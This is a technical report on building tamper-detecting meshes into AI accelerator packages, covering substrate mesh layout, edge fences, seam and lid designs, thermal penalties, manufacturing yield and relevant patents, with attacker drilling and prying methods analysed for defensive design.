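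Meshes on silicon dies usually take a full layer, which *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a survey of chip protection, calls prohibitively expensive for technologies with few wiring layers. A substrate with 20 layers can more easily spare one, but manufacturers normally keep the number of layers equal on both sides of the core so that the substrate stays flat. A mesh layer added near the solder balls therefore requires another new layer near the dies, although that layer can carry power. AI chips are already driving up substrate size and layer counts, according to an industry association quoted by I-Connect007. Kyocera's limit for volume production is ten layers a side, so adding a mesh to an accelerator that already uses ten would require a process that Kyocera offers only as samples.

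### Openings for power and signals

At a spacing of 1 mm, the example substrate has about 4,900 solder balls. Some packages have more. TechInsights' *Broadcom BCM88920 StrataDNX™ Ramon3 51.2Tb/s Fabric Element BGA Exploratory Packaging Report* mentions over 9,000 connections on a large network switch chip.

Suppose each solder pad is 0.5 mm wide and the mesh has to stay 30 µm away from other copper. In the outermost layer, each pad makes an opening 560 µm wide in the mesh. These openings take up 25% of the area and leave room for about 74 m of trace. One layer further in, each 85 µm via land makes an opening 145 µm wide. With one via per ball, these openings take up only 1.7% of the area.

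Most balls carry power or ground, though, and may need several vias each. *Occamy* (2025) describes a research processor with two compute chiplets and two memory stacks. Its package has 2,011 pins and uses 877 of them for inputs and outputs, leaving about 56% for power and ground. If 60% of the balls in the earlier example have four vias and the rest have one, there are about 13,700 vias and the lost area rises to 4.6%.

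The size of each opening matters more than the total area. With the opening as the gap, the single-layer formula gives a detectable hole diameter there equal to the opening's width plus 40 µm.

| Feature passing through the mesh | Width of opening | Detectable hole |
|---|---|---|
| Solder pad, with the mesh in the outermost layer | 560 µm | 600 µm |
| Single via, with the mesh one layer further in | 145 µm | 185 µm |
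| Four vias packed together | about 245 µm | about 285 µm |
| High-speed signal pad with the copper above it removed | at least 500 µm | at least 540 µm |
| Pair of high-speed pads sharing one opening | at least 500 × 1,500 µm | at least 540 µm |

Even a single via makes the mesh miss its 100 µm target. Drilling through the via destroys the conductor, but an attacker can probably tolerate losing one power connection out of thousands. Spreading the vias apart, with at least one mesh trace between neighbours, avoids the larger opening that four packed vias would make.

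High-speed signals require the largest openings in the mesh. A solder pad and the copper above it act as a capacitor. With 30 µm of insulating film between them, a 0.5 mm pad has a capacitance of about 0.19 pF. A link that carries 200 Gb/s with four signal levels has important frequencies up to about 50 GHz, where this capacitance has an impedance of about 17 Ω. A typical signal line has an impedance of 50 Ω, so a large part of the signal would reflect. Designers therefore remove the copper above such pads, and the mesh would need an opening there too. The two pads of a differential pair, which carries a signal and its inverse, often share one opening. At 0.5 × 1.5 mm, this is the largest unprotected opening in the example.

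A second mesh layer can cover most of the openings in the first. IBM's patent *Circuit boards and electronic packages with embedded tamper-respondent sensor* describes a related arrangement for multilayer circuit boards, in which signals from outside enter between two mesh layers and then go up through vias in the upper one. IBM also suggests offsetting vias between layers so that they don't form a straight path inward. Signals can enter IBM's board from the side, but they enter a package from directly below, so both of the package's mesh layers need openings, and each conductor has to run sideways between them.

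If the sideways step is 200 µm and the mats are 90 µm apart, a drill would have to enter at about 66° from vertical to pass through both openings, which seems impractical. A drill going straight up through the lower opening would hit intact traces in the upper mat, which detect a 70 µm hole.

The sideways step adds some resistance to the power supply. If all of Rubin's 2,300 W arrived at 0.8 V, the current would be about 2,900 A. A step 200 µm long and 200 µm wide in 15 µm copper has a resistance of about 1.15 mΩ. With one step at each of 1,500 supply balls and 1,500 ground balls, the steps would waste about 13 W and lower the voltage by about 4 mV, both roughly 0.5%. This loss is undesirable but probably too small to rule the design out.

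High-speed signals tolerate sideways steps less well, since every change of direction or layer can cause a reflection, so their openings may have to line up in both mats. The designer can put these openings near the edge of the package, in the rim about 8.5 mm wide that the interposer doesn't cover. An attacker who drilled up through one would come out beside the interposer and would still have to work sideways to reach the dies. Drilling through the pad would also break that signal line, which the accelerator could detect.

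### The edge of the substrate

An attacker could also drill horizontally into the edge of the substrate, above the mesh. IBM guards against this with frames, traces that run around the protected volume in the layers above the mesh. In the build-up layers, where the copper is about 15 µm thick and the gaps between layers about 30 µm, a frame in every layer would detect a 60 µm hole.

The core has copper only on its faces, so frames leave an unprotected band 400 to 1,600 µm high all the way around. The flexible-cover design had a vertical protection structure inside its circuit board for the same reason. A package could protect this band with a fence of plated holes through the core, joined alternately at the top and bottom into one long trace.

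Kyocera's thin-core process appears to allow holes 70 µm wide and 160 µm apart, centre to centre, in a core 200 µm thick. One row would detect a horizontal hole of 230 µm, and two staggered rows would detect one of 150 µm, which meets the 200 µm target for the sides. Each row around the example substrate needs about 1,750 holes. A large accelerator probably needs a thicker core, with larger holes that are farther apart. If the holes were 100 µm wide and 250 µm apart, centre to centre, meeting the target would take three staggered rows, which would detect a horizontal hole of about 183 µm.

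### One loop or many segments

A single loop needs only two connections to the monitor and detects any clean break, but it is much worse at detecting a bridge. Suppose an attacker solders a wire across the loop so that current skips a strip 1 mm wide, then cuts through the strip. In a mesh with 70 mm sides, the wire bypasses 1/70 of the trace, so the resistance falls by 1.4%. Cooling the package by about 4 °C lowers the resistance by the same amount.

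Dividing the mesh into 100 segments, each 7 × 7 mm, makes the same bridge much easier to detect, because it now removes a seventh of one segment's trace and lowers that segment's resistance by 14%. The monitor can also compare neighbouring segments, which should be at nearly the same temperature. An example in IBM's patent has 30 zones in each mat and four in each frame, 68 in all. The zones connect to Wheatstone bridges, circuits that respond to a difference between resistances and mostly ignore a change common to them. An attacker can still leave the resistance almost unchanged by rerouting every cut trace separately, but this takes one new connection per trace.

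Segmenting a mesh adds wiring, and a hundred separate segments need 200 connections to the monitor. Immler and colleagues used a matrix that needs fewer, with 16 electrodes in one layer crossing 16 in the other. It takes 64 connections, two per electrode, and has 256 crossings where capacitance can be measured. They also interleaved the electrodes so that neighbouring traces belong to different circuits and a bridge between them shows up as a short. A package with two mesh layers could use the same layout, and its crossing traces would also detect a thin blade.

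### Copper or a resistive conductor

Copper is the obvious material because the manufacturer already plates it, but it also takes solder well, which makes it easier for an attacker to solder a bridge. IBM prefers nickel-phosphorus because solder and conductive adhesive bond poorly to it, and lists two commercial resistive materials as alternatives. A resistive film can also be much thinner than plated copper, so it should be harder to see in an X-ray image.

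A thin film has a much higher resistance, so a single long loop may be too slow for a tamper response. A trace 98 m long and 20 µm wide contains 4.9 million squares, so with a film of 25 Ω per square, a common grade, its total resistance is about 120 MΩ. The capacitance between the trace and the copper around it would be roughly 12 nF, so a signal would take on the order of a second to get through. Splitting the trace into 100 segments gives each segment a hundredth of the resistance and capacitance, which cuts the delay to a fraction of a millisecond.

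The main obstacle to a resistive mesh is manufacturing. In IBM's process, the manufacturer starts with a sheet of resistive material topped with copper and etches each in turn. This is closer to how manufacturers pattern the core than to how they plate build-up layers, so a substrate maker would have to qualify a new material and process. Immler and colleagues also point out that if a mesh relies only on resistance, an attacker can measure a trace and replace it with a matching resistor. For a first design, copper in two interleaved layers seems the better choice. It needs no new material, and measuring capacitance as well as resistance would partly offset copper's disadvantages.

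### What the mesh takes from the rest of the package

The power engineers are likely to object first, because at 2,900 A every additional microohm in the supply path wastes about 8 W. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of ways to bring current up from beneath the processor, finds that package resistance has fallen slowly compared with the growth in power loss. In a design review, a voltage map of the dies shows lower voltage above missing vias or narrowed planes, and some of the remaining vias may exceed their current limit. The usual remedy is to add vias, which puts more openings in the mesh.

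Future power designs could ease this conflict by moving the voltage regulator into the package, as the same review describes. If the package took in 6 V instead of 0.8 V, the current through the solder balls would fall from about 2,900 A to 380 A, and the mesh would need far fewer openings for power.

High-speed signals also need an unbroken copper ground plane beside them to carry their return current. A mesh is a poor substitute because its traces are thin and connect to a measuring circuit instead of ground. If a mesh layer replaces the ground plane next to a signal layer, the simulated impedance of the signal lines shifts, more of the signal reflects, and neighbouring lines interfere with each other. Signals can also couple into the mesh and disturb the monitor's readings. Keeping a ground plane between the mesh and any signal layer prevents most of these problems but adds a layer. The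 flexible cover has grounded shields on both sides of its electrodes for a similar purpose.

A solid plane is nearly all copper, while a mesh of 20 µm traces at a 50 µm pitch covers 40% of its layer. If the matching layer on the other side of the core has much more copper, the two sides expand differently and the substrate warps. The margin for warpage is already small because the silicon on top expands so little. *Full-Scale GPU-Accelerated Transient EM-Thermal-Mechanical Co-Simulation for Early-Stage Design of Advanced Packages* (2026) uses expansion coefficients of 17 parts per million per degree for copper and 2.6 for silicon. At those values, heating by 220 °C for soldering would lengthen 50 mm of copper by 187 µm and 50 mm of silicon by 29 µm.

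Reviewers would notice the imbalance first in a list of copper coverage by layer, then in a simulation or measurement of how the package warps as it heats up. Filling the matching layer to the same 40% corrects the imbalance but leaves less copper to carry power. A warpage simulation that averages the copper in each layer can miss stress at individual mesh traces. The 2026 simulation avoids averaging by giving every feature its own material properties. It covers a 60 × 60 mm package with 26 layers, so checking a mesh in this detail looks feasible, although 98 m of fine trace would make the model much larger.

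### How yield falls with area

A power plane can tolerate a small missing patch of copper, but one break in a mesh trace makes the mesh defective. If defects occur at random with an average density D, the Poisson model gives the share of mesh layers with none at all:

Y = e^(−DA)

A is the area of the mesh, and D includes only defects large enough to break a trace or join two. The table gives the yield of one mesh layer under the interposer only (28 cm²), under the example substrate (49 cm²), and under a package of 70 × 105 mm (73.5 cm²).

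| Defects per cm² | 28 cm² | 49 cm² | 73.5 cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| 0.005 | 87% | 78% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 76% | 61% | 48% |
| 0.02 | 57% | 38% | 23% |

The densities are illustrative because manufacturers don't publish theirs. To reach 99% on the example substrate, a manufacturer could allow only about two such defects per square metre.

Finer traces raise D because small particles are more common than large ones. If the frequency of defects falls with the cube of their size, which is a standard assumption, halving the widths of both traces and gaps quadruples D. The example mesh has a quarter of the flexible cover's pitch, so D would be 16 times as high in an equally clean factory. Its area is also a quarter of the cover's, so it would have four times as many expected defects. If 95% of the covers were free of defects, about 81% of the substrate meshes would be.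 Substrate factories are probably cleaner, but a mesh should still be no finer than the threat requires.

The yield loss from a mesh adds to the substrate's existing losses. TrendForce (2026) reports an initial yield target of 50% for a supplier's substrates for EMIB, Intel's method of embedding small silicon bridges in the substrate. A mesh layer with a yield of 95% would lower that to 47.5%, and a yield of 78% would lower it to 39%. Yields normally improve as production matures. Evertiq (2025) reports that the Japanese manufacturer Toppan has added inspection and tighter control of foreign particles to a line for larger and thicker substrates. Both measures would also help in making a mesh.

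The Poisson model somewhat overestimates the share of defective substrates, because real defects tend to cluster and so more of them fall on substrates that are already defective. A continuity test passes a trace that is almost severed, which may then crack in service and cause a false alarm. The manufacturer adds the layers nearest the solder balls near the end, so a defect there ruins a nearly finished substrate, but the manufacturer can find most defects before anyone mounts expensive dies on the substrate.

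Because the mesh is divided into segments, the manufacturer can accept one that has a defect. At 0.005 defects per cm², only 61% of substrates with two mesh layers would have no defect in either layer. If the manufacturer accepts one faulty segment per substrate and records it in the monitor, the yield rises to about 91%. The other layer still covers the affected area, but vias there have only one layer of protection, so no faulty segment should lie beneath the guarantee processor. The record of faulty segments would also have to stay secret, because an attacker could use it to choose where to drill.

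### Would an interposer carry the mesh better?

An interposer offers much finer wiring. SHIELD USA, a research programme led by Arizona State University, aims to shrink traces and gaps on moulded substrates from 2 µm to 0.5 µm, according to the university's *Building an innovative and robust domestic advanced packaging ecosystem*. An interposer would also put the monitor very close to the mesh.

A mesh closer to the dies must detect smaller holes, however. The interposer in *Occamy* is 120 µm thick. If the mesh lay on its underside, a drill that can cut to 15 times its diameter could reach the dies through a hole only 8 µm wide. A mesh with 2 µm traces and gaps would detect a 6 µm hole, but covering 2,800 mm² would take 700 m of trace. Each connection to the substrate would also leave an opening in the mesh many times wider than 8 µm. On the upper side, the connections are smaller and about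 45 µm apart, but the memory wiring needs that space.

*FoldedHexaTorus* (2025), a paper on connecting chiplets, notes that organic substrates can exceed the lithographic reticle limit, while passive silicon interposers are more expensive and complex to make. Active interposers, which contain transistors, cost even more and can cause heat problems. But in a mesh, transistors beside the traces could select and measure many segments without a separate connection from each segment to a die.

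A large mesh therefore belongs in the substrate, and an interposer is better suited to a small additional mesh beneath the guarantee processor and monitor. Covering 10 × 10 mm with 2 µm traces and gaps takes only 25 m of trace.

Published chiplet-security designs use the interposer differently. *InterPUF* (2026) proposes an interposer with a grid of communication links whose signal delays vary from unit to unit. Comparing the delays along pairs of routes identifies the interposer and can reveal a tampered route. Because the links carry data and are not spaced to catch a drill, a hole between them could go undetected. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) places security logic in an active interposer but includes no tamper-sensing mesh. The logic and other cells fill only 2.68% of the available area, which limits the loss of yield.

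*ChipletQuake* (2025) describes a way to detect tampering without a mesh. A circuit on a trusted chiplet measures the impedance of the power network it shares with the interposer and other chiplets, and physical changes to any of them can alter the reading. This could complement a substrate mesh, particularly where power vias leave openings. However, in an accelerator with thousands of parallel power connections, the loss of one via might change the impedance too little to detect. The method also works only while the trusted chiplet has power.

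Companies have patented several ways to put a mesh into a package:

- Peytavy and Croguennec (2010), in *Secure connector grid array package*, stack one substrate on another and monitor the current in an electrical shield.
- Eaton (2011), in *General purpose ball grid array security cap*, puts an anti-tamper mesh in the substrate of a cap with its own chip and solder balls.
- Buer and Kaufmann (2014), in *Embedded package security tamper mesh*, run protective bond wires above the wires that carry sensitive signals. Accelerator dies connect through solder bumps, so they have no such wires to protect.
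- *Packaging Techniques for Backside Mesh Connectivity* (2023) covers ways of connecting a mesh on a die to the package substrate.

Products on sale tend to keep the mesh on the die, as Microchip does in its PolarFire programmable chips. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues observe in *ToSHI*, a survey of security in multi-chip packages, that packaging research has mainly concerned reliability and barely addressed security. That may be why no published substrate design seems to combine a full-area mesh with the power and signal connections of an AI accelerator. A useful next step would be to build such a substrate without working dies and measure its yield, its warpage and the largest openings in its mesh.

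## Putting a mesh in the lid and sealing it to the stiffener ring

Most of an accelerator's heat leaves through the top of the package, so any mesh above the dies has to let it pass. The traces can be much coarser than those in the substrate, with widths and gaps of 100 µm over most of the top. The insulation around the traces is a bigger problem, because most electrical insulators conduct heat poorly. An attacker can also try to separate the lid, stiffener ring and substrate where they meet.

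### Where the mesh could go

A designer can put the mesh on the underside of the lid, between two layers of the lid, on the backs of the dies, or only in a frame around the dies.

A mesh on the underside of the lid covers the compute dies, the memory stacks and everything between them. On the example package with 70 mm sides, it needs about 25 m of trace, a quarter as much as the substrate mesh. An attacker can mill away most of the lid without touching the traces, but still has to get through the mesh to reach the silicon. Rubin's lid comes in two pieces, which would add a joint for the traces to cross.

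A layered lid holds the mesh between two plates. The outer plate protects the traces from scratches and liquid metal when a technician changes the cold plate. The heat has also begun to spread sideways by the time it reaches the traces. But the manufacturer has to bond the two plates across their whole area, and any bubble in that bond blocks heat.

Traces on the back of a die protect only that die. The memory stacks, the gaps between dies and the edge of the interposer remain exposed unless memory makers add their own meshes. This placement therefore protects keys and a guarantee processor on the compute die better than it protects memory traffic.

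A mesh frame around the dies puts no extra material in the main heat path. But if its opening is as large as the interposer, more than half of the example package has no mesh above it, and an attacker can mill straight down through the lid to a compute die. A frame is mainly useful for detecting attackers who pry the lid off or cut in near the edge.

| Placement | Leaves uncovered | In the main heat path | Works without a lid |
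|---|---|---|---|
| Underside of the lid | Sides and lid seam | Yes | No |
| Between two layers of the lid | Sides and lid seam | Yes, after some spreading | No |
| Backs of the compute dies | Memory stacks, gaps between dies, sides | Yes | Yes |
| Frame around the dies | Backs of all dies | No | Yes, on the stiffener ring |

Packages without a lid may become more common because they are easier to cool. In these packages, the mesh has to go on the dies, with a frame on the stiffener ring. Running coolant directly over pillars on the backs of the dies would leave little flat surface for the mesh. A mesh in the base of the cold plate would cover everything beneath it, but technicians would open the boundary each time they changed the cold plate.

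Petrie and Aarne suggest enclosing the cooler along with the chip. The coolant pipes could pass through the boundary behind a protective layer that lets liquid through, or coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall. Both arrangements avoid a layer between the silicon and the cold plate, but the enclosure would be much larger than a package.

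### How much a layer heats the silicon

When heat flows evenly through a flat layer, the temperature difference across it is

ΔT = Pt/(kA)

P is the power passing through, t the thickness of the layer, k its thermal conductivity and A its area. Petrie and Aarne give 1,200 W for Nvidia's B200, whose two compute dies have about 1,600 mm² of silicon. Flexible circuits usually use polyimide film, with a conductivity of about 0.2 W/m·K. A 50 µm film would give

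ΔT = (1,200 W × 50 µm) / (0.2 W/m·K × 1,600 mm²) ≈ 188 K

No accelerator could run that hot. Silicon dioxide conducts heat about seven times as well, at 1.4 W/m·K, and a chip factory can deposit it in much thinner layers. A total of 5 µm, enough to insulate two layers of thin traces, adds only about 2.7 K.

Rubin's maximum of 2,300 W nearly doubles these figures. The table assumes the same silicon area for Rubin. It also assumes that all the heat passes through the compute dies, which somewhat overstates the rise because the memory stacks and smaller chiplets give off part of the heat. The ceramic and silicon entries use typical conductivities and leave out the joints that would hold those layers in place.

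| Layer | Thickness | Conductivity | Rise at 1,200 W | Rise at 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyimide film | 50 µm | 0.2 W/m·K | 188 K | 359 K |
| Thin polyimide coating | 5 µm | 0.2 W/m·K | 19 K | 36 K |
| Silicon dioxide | 5 µm | 1.4 W/m·K | 2.7 K | 5.1 K |
| Aluminium nitride ceramic | 380 µm | 170 W/m·K | 1.7 K | 3.2 K |
| Silicon | 100 µm | 120 W/m·K | 0.6 K | 1.2 K |

Polyimide is therefore unusable above the compute dies. It would not work above the memory either, because if a stack gave off 40 W over 120 mm², a 50 µm film would make it about 83 K hotter.

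Even if the outer part of a layered lid first spread 2,300 W perfectly over all 4,900 mm² of the example package, the same film would still add 117 K, while 5 µm of silicon dioxide would add 1.7 K.

Even an extra 5 K reduces performance somewhat. Suppose the coolant is 50 K below the silicon's maximum allowed temperature, and the existing layers use all of that margin at 2,300 W. With the silicon dioxide added, the accelerator would have to run at about 2,090 W, or 9% less, to stay within the limit. Reducing the insulation to 2 µm would shrink the loss to about 4%.

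These calculations assume uniform heating, but real dies heat unevenly. *Space-CIM* (2026), a paper on accelerators for spacecraft, describes how power in a conventional accelerator such as Nvidia's A100 concentrates in hot spots on the GPU die. This warms the memory stacks and forces the chip to slow down. At a hot spot with three times the average power density, the silicon dioxide would add about 15 K instead of 5 K.

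Moving voltage regulators onto the die could make the hot spots worse. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* gives a figure of more than 10 W/mm² for such regulators, while the average over the compute dies is 0.75 W/mm² at 1,200 W and about 1.4 W/mm² at 2,300 W. At 10 W/mm² the silicon dioxide would add 36 K, although the heat spreads somewhat on its way up through the silicon. The same review puts the limit of fan cooling at about 1.5 W/mm², so an air-cooled accelerator at Rubin's power would have almost no cooling capacity to spare for a mesh. The limit it gives for microchannels, tiny coolant passages close to the chip, is about 7.9 W/mm².

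*Beyond HBM-on-GPU* (Chen, Lofrano and colleagues, 2026) modelled memory stacked on top of a GPU, using a realistic, uneven map of the GPU's power. Stack height did the most to limit peak temperature, but an extra tier for memory controllers and communication circuits added only a moderate penalty. This is mildly encouraging for a mesh on its own thin piece of silicon. Before choosing a thickness, a designer would need a similar model that includes the mesh and its joints.

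### Broadcom's second substrate

Buer and Kaufmann describe a cage of bond wires and also a way to put a mesh over a die without altering the die. In this second design, which Broadcom patented, a moulded encapsulant covers the die on an ordinary package substrate. A second substrate, carrying a mesh of one or more layers, lies on top and extends beyond the die on every side. A ring of solder balls around the die joins the two substrates and carries the mesh signals. The circuit that drives the mesh is in a secure area of the die, so its connections never leave the protected space.

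The patent describes two versions of the ring. In one, the balls stand directly on the lower substrate and must be taller than the encapsulant, which may require a custom mould. In the other, the balls rest on spacers set into the encapsulant, so their height doesn't depend on the die's.

The balls also help to protect the sides. Buer and Kaufmann place them as close together as possible and give neighbouring balls opposite polarity, so that a metal tool touching two neighbours causes a short. But the ring of balls is coarser than the traces. Balls 0.3 mm wide and 0.5 mm apart, centre to centre, leave gaps of 0.2 mm. By the single-layer formula, a hole must be at least 0.8 mm wide to be certain to sever a ball, which is four times the target for the sides. A second, staggered ring would reduce this to 0.55 mm.

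An accelerator would overheat under a direct copy of the patent's design. At 1,200 W, an organic substrate 200 µm thick with a conductivity of 0.4 W/m·K would add about 375 K to the die temperature, even without the encapsulant. The patent's examples are security processors for card readers and keypads, which run much cooler. An accelerator would need either an opening above the compute dies or a ceramic substrate, such as aluminium nitride. Manufacturers can fire tungsten traces inside this ceramic, which would suit a layered lid.

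The same patent describes a mesh on a separate silicon die, at least as large as the protected die and stacked above it. Bond wires on all sides connect the mesh die to the substrate. They can be closer together than solder balls, so they protect the sides better. Silicon conducts heat well, but the joint between the two dies must too. At 2,300 W, a 10 µm layer of adhesive with a conductivity of 1 W/m·K would add 14 K, more than ten times as much as 100 µm of silicon. A soldered joint would conduct heat much better.

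A mesh on a separate part also has a commercial advantage. Buer and Kaufmann point out that when the mesh is built into the die, every customer gets it whether they need it or not. An accelerator maker could keep one die design and add the mesh only to packages intended for a verification agreement.

### Reaching a mesh on the back of the die

The transistors and solder bumps of an accelerator die face down, so a mesh on its back has no direct connection to the circuits that monitor it. *Packaging Techniques for Backside Mesh Connectivity*, a patent from Cryptography Research, routes the connection around the outside of the die. After normal fabrication, the manufacturer patterns metal on the back of the wafer with a fairly cheap process for adding wiring layers. Bond wires connect pads on this metal to pads on the substrate. Traces in the substrate lead to solder bumps under the die, which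 connect to the monitoring circuit.

The circuit can check whether current still flows through the mesh or compare its impedance with a stored value. One version divides the metal into six resistors and measures them separately. Another uses their resistances as a PUF, so that cutting or replacing metal destroys the key. This fits Petrie and Aarne's recommendation for an enclosure that prevents anyone from reaching the wires or registers holding a PUF key without first destroying the PUF.

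Metal on the back also absorbs the faint infrared light that circuits emit, which an attacker could otherwise record through the silicon. But a single layer of 100 µm traces and gaps covers only half the surface. Two staggered layers would cover the gaps, though they would need more insulation.

The patent's alternative to bond wires is a through-silicon via (TSV), a conductor that passes vertically through the die. Cryptography Research calls TSVs specialised and relatively expensive. Manufacturers may also have to thin the die to make them, leaving less silicon for a focused ion beam to dig through. Cost is a weaker objection for accelerators, whose memory stacks already depend on TSVs, but adding them to a compute die would still mean changing its design.

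Bond wires seem hard to fit in an accelerator. The dies sit close to one another and to the memory on an interposer, so the wires would have to land on the interposer at whichever edges have room. Each wire also loops above the back of the die, where the lid or cold plate presses down, so the manufacturer would have to cut a recess for the loops and keep any liquid metal away from them. TSVs seem better for a new die design, while bond wires seem useful for trying the idea on an existing die.

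Neither the Broadcom patent nor the Cryptography Research patent reports an attack on a finished package. A patent shows that someone has worked out a design, but it doesn't show that anyone has built it or that it resists a capable attacker.

In a package with a lid, the mesh traces can go on the silicon or the lid. A polished wafer is much easier to coat than a machined copper lid. Copper also expands more than 30 times as much as silicon dioxide, so thin insulation on a copper lid could crack as the lid heats and cools. A sensible first design would put a thin mesh on the backs of the compute dies and a ceramic-based mesh in the lid above the memory stacks and the rim. The two meshes should overlap at the edges of the compute dies so that no straight path leads between them.

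### Carrying the mesh across the seam

A package with a separate ring has two seams, one between the lid and the ring and one between the ring and the substrate. A lid with its own raised edge can sit directly on the substrate, which leaves only one seam. In either design, an attacker can drill along the adhesive, slice through it with a thin blade, dissolve it, or pry the parts apart.

Traces on the two facing surfaces protect against the drill. Suppose that one trace runs all the way around the package on the underside of the ring and another on the substrate, directly below it. The adhesive between them has thickness g and each trace has thickness t. A horizontal hole that leaves a sliver of both traces can be almost g + 2t high, so the smallest hole certain to sever one has a diameter of

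d = 2t + g

This is the single-layer formula applied to a drill entering from the side. With traces 15 µm thick on both surfaces and 50 µm of adhesive between them, the detectable diameter is 80 µm, well below the 200 µm target for the sides. With 150 µm of adhesive, it would be 180 µm, which still meets the target. If only one surface has a trace, the drill can pass on the other side of the adhesive and miss it.

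A blade 50 µm thick could still slice through the middle of a 150 µm adhesive layer and leave both traces whole. Detecting the cut requires conductors that cross the adhesive, such as solder balls, posts, or dots of conductive adhesive. The designer can join them into one chain, like the fence of plated holes through the substrate's core. They need not be very close together, because a blade has to cut a wide slot to give useful access.

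Another way to protect the joint is to overlap the meshes. *Tamper detection at enclosure-to-board interface* (Busby, Higby and colleagues, IBM, 2020) describes a design in which the mesh layers in the circuit board extend past the foot of the enclosure. Someone drilling in at an angle then has to avoid those layers, the mesh in the enclosure and the frames of traces inside the board. A package can do the same by extending its substrate mesh past the ring to the edge.

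Manufacturers often leave a small gap in the adhesive under a lid so that hot air can escape during soldering. In a protected package, they have to either give this vent a bent path with traces along it or close it after soldering.

### Traces that fail when the joint does

IBM has patented several ways to make traces in a seam break more easily than traces elsewhere. All of these methods are for an enclosure glued to a circuit board, but the geometry resembles that of a lid or ring glued to a substrate.

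*Enclosure-to-board interface with tamper-detect circuit(s)* (Fadden, Busby and colleagues, 2020) describes a zigzag trace that runs under the foot of the enclosure, with right-angled or sharper bends. Pulling the enclosure upwards concentrates stress at the bends, where the trace tends to snap. A patterned coating covers only some stretches of the trace. The adhesive grips the coated and bare stretches differently, so stress also builds up where they meet. Vias through the board can anchor the trace at the bends. Glass beads about 50 µm across, mixed into the adhesive, set its thickness.

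An earlier version in the same patent has a ring of tiny surface-mounted components beside the joint, each just a short piece of wire. The adhesive covers them and pulls them off their pads when someone lifts the enclosure. IBM wires this ring in series with the monitor's power supply, so a break registers as a loss of power, which the monitor already detects. The zigzag trace does the same job in less space, which is important because the edge of a package is crowded.

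In Busby and colleagues' design, a flexible mesh lines the enclosure and wraps around its foot into the joint. A laser removes patches of the mesh's protective cover so that the adhesive bonds directly to the copper. The patent gives a wavelength of 1,030 nm, which copper reflects, and 300-femtosecond pulses, which are short enough to remove polyimide without heating the trace. Bare and covered patches can alternate at different intervals around the edge, such as every 1, 3 or 5 mm, and the covered patches hold the traces clear of the board. An angled beam can also weaken a trace further by cutting away some of the support under it.

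All these designs depend on the adhesive holding the trace more firmly than the layer beneath does. *Tamper-respondent assemblies with bond protection* (Brodsky, Busby and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a rule for choosing the adhesive, and also covers an attacker who softens the adhesive instead of pulling on it. Its design puts traces containing carbon or silver in direct contact with the adhesive, so that a solvent that attacks the adhesive is likely to damage or dissolve the traces too. These traces can be wider and farther apart than those in the main mesh, since a solvent spreads over an area. They can also lie against a heat spreader, so the idea is directly relevant to a lid.

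The protection depends on the adhesive and the trace being vulnerable to the same solvents. An attacker who finds a solvent that softens the adhesive without damaging the trace can open the joint and leave the circuit unbroken. Fadden and colleagues mention using two adhesives with different properties, which forces the attacker to find a way through both. IBM's patents don't report tests with particular solvents, so a package designer would have to test the chosen materials against a range of them.

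An accelerator also strains its seams much more than an HSM does. If the lid and substrate differ in thermal expansion by only 2 parts per million per °C, warming a package with 70 mm sides by 60 °C shifts them by about 6 µm relative to each other at the corners, which are about 49 mm from the centre. This shears a 50 µm layer of adhesive by 12% and happens again whenever the workload starts and stops. A stiff adhesive passes more of the strain to the traces, which are designed to break, so false alarms become more likely. A soft adhesive protects the traces but may stretch instead of tearing them when an attacker lifts the lid.

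Thickening the adhesive to 150 µm cuts the shear to 4% and still meets the target for drilled holes. For a package, a fairly thick, flexible adhesive with conductors crossing it looks more durable than IBM's thin joint with traces at the point of failure. The conductors must also bend, so tall posts would last longer than flat solder joints.

### Traces on the stiffener ring

The ring also needs a mesh because an attacker can drill through it as easily as through the lid. Laser direct structuring is one way to make traces on a three-dimensional part. The manufacturer moulds the part from a plastic that contains a metal compound. A laser then draws the pattern, activating the compound and roughening the surface. When the part is placed in a chemical bath, copper grows only where the laser has passed. The manufacturer then plates the copper with nickel and, optionally, gold.

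Laser direct structuring follows corners well, so one continuous trace can run across the outer face of a ring, over its edge and into the joint. It can also draw the up-and-down traces that detect a horizontal blade. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Using Laser Direct Structuring (LDS) to Create Robust Hardware Security Devices* puts the laser time for two square inches of traces at under 20 seconds. That area is several times what a ring 2.5 mm high around the example package needs. Because the laser works from a file, the manufacturer could vary the pattern between units at little cost.

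However, the traces are too coarse. The article gives widths and gaps on the order of 0.005 to 0.010 inches, or 127 to 254 µm. At the finer end, one layer can detect holes down to 381 µm. Perfectly staggered traces on the inner and outer faces would lower that to 254 µm, still above the 200 µm target. A supplier of the process wrote the article, which gives no test results to support its claim that such a circuit is "almost impossible to breach without detection."

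A plastic ring would also be less stiff. Manufacturers usually make the ring from metal because it has to keep the substrate flat. If the plastic has a tenth of copper's stiffness, a plastic ring would have to be about 2.2 times as high as a copper one of the same width to resist bending equally well, and the lid limits its height. A plastic sleeve around a metal ring would avoid this but take up room at the edge of the package.

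A strip of flexible circuit glued around a metal ring looks more practical. The ring is outside the main heat path, so polyimide is acceptable there. Two staggered layers of 100 µm traces would just meet the 200 µm target. The strip can also wrap under the ring and into the adhesive, as in the design of Busby and colleagues, so the mesh on the ring and the traces in the seam need no separate connection. The strip's two ends should overlap, because a butt joint would leave a vertical gap.

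### Assembly failures and rework

A mesh can pass its electrical test and still fail to protect the package. For example, a bubble in the adhesive can leave part of a seam open without breaking the traces beside it. Inspection therefore has to cover the joints as well as the circuit.

| Failure | Consequence | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked joint in a conductor crossing the seam | Breaks the circuit, perhaps only when hot or cold | Record resistance during repeated heating and cooling |
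| Void in the seam adhesive | Opens a path inward and leaves traces without a grip | Acoustic microscopy, which maps ultrasound echoes |
| Void between die and lid | Creates a hot spot | Acoustic microscopy, then a temperature map under load |
| Lid shifted sideways | Misses contacts or opens gaps between meshes | X-ray images of alignment marks |
| Tilted lid | Leaves the adhesive too thick on one side | Height measurements at the corners |
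| Pinhole in the insulation | Shorts the mesh to the lid or thermal metal | Insulation test at raised voltage |
| Trace damaged before bonding | Leaves a weak spot that may break later | Resistance measurements before and after lid attachment |

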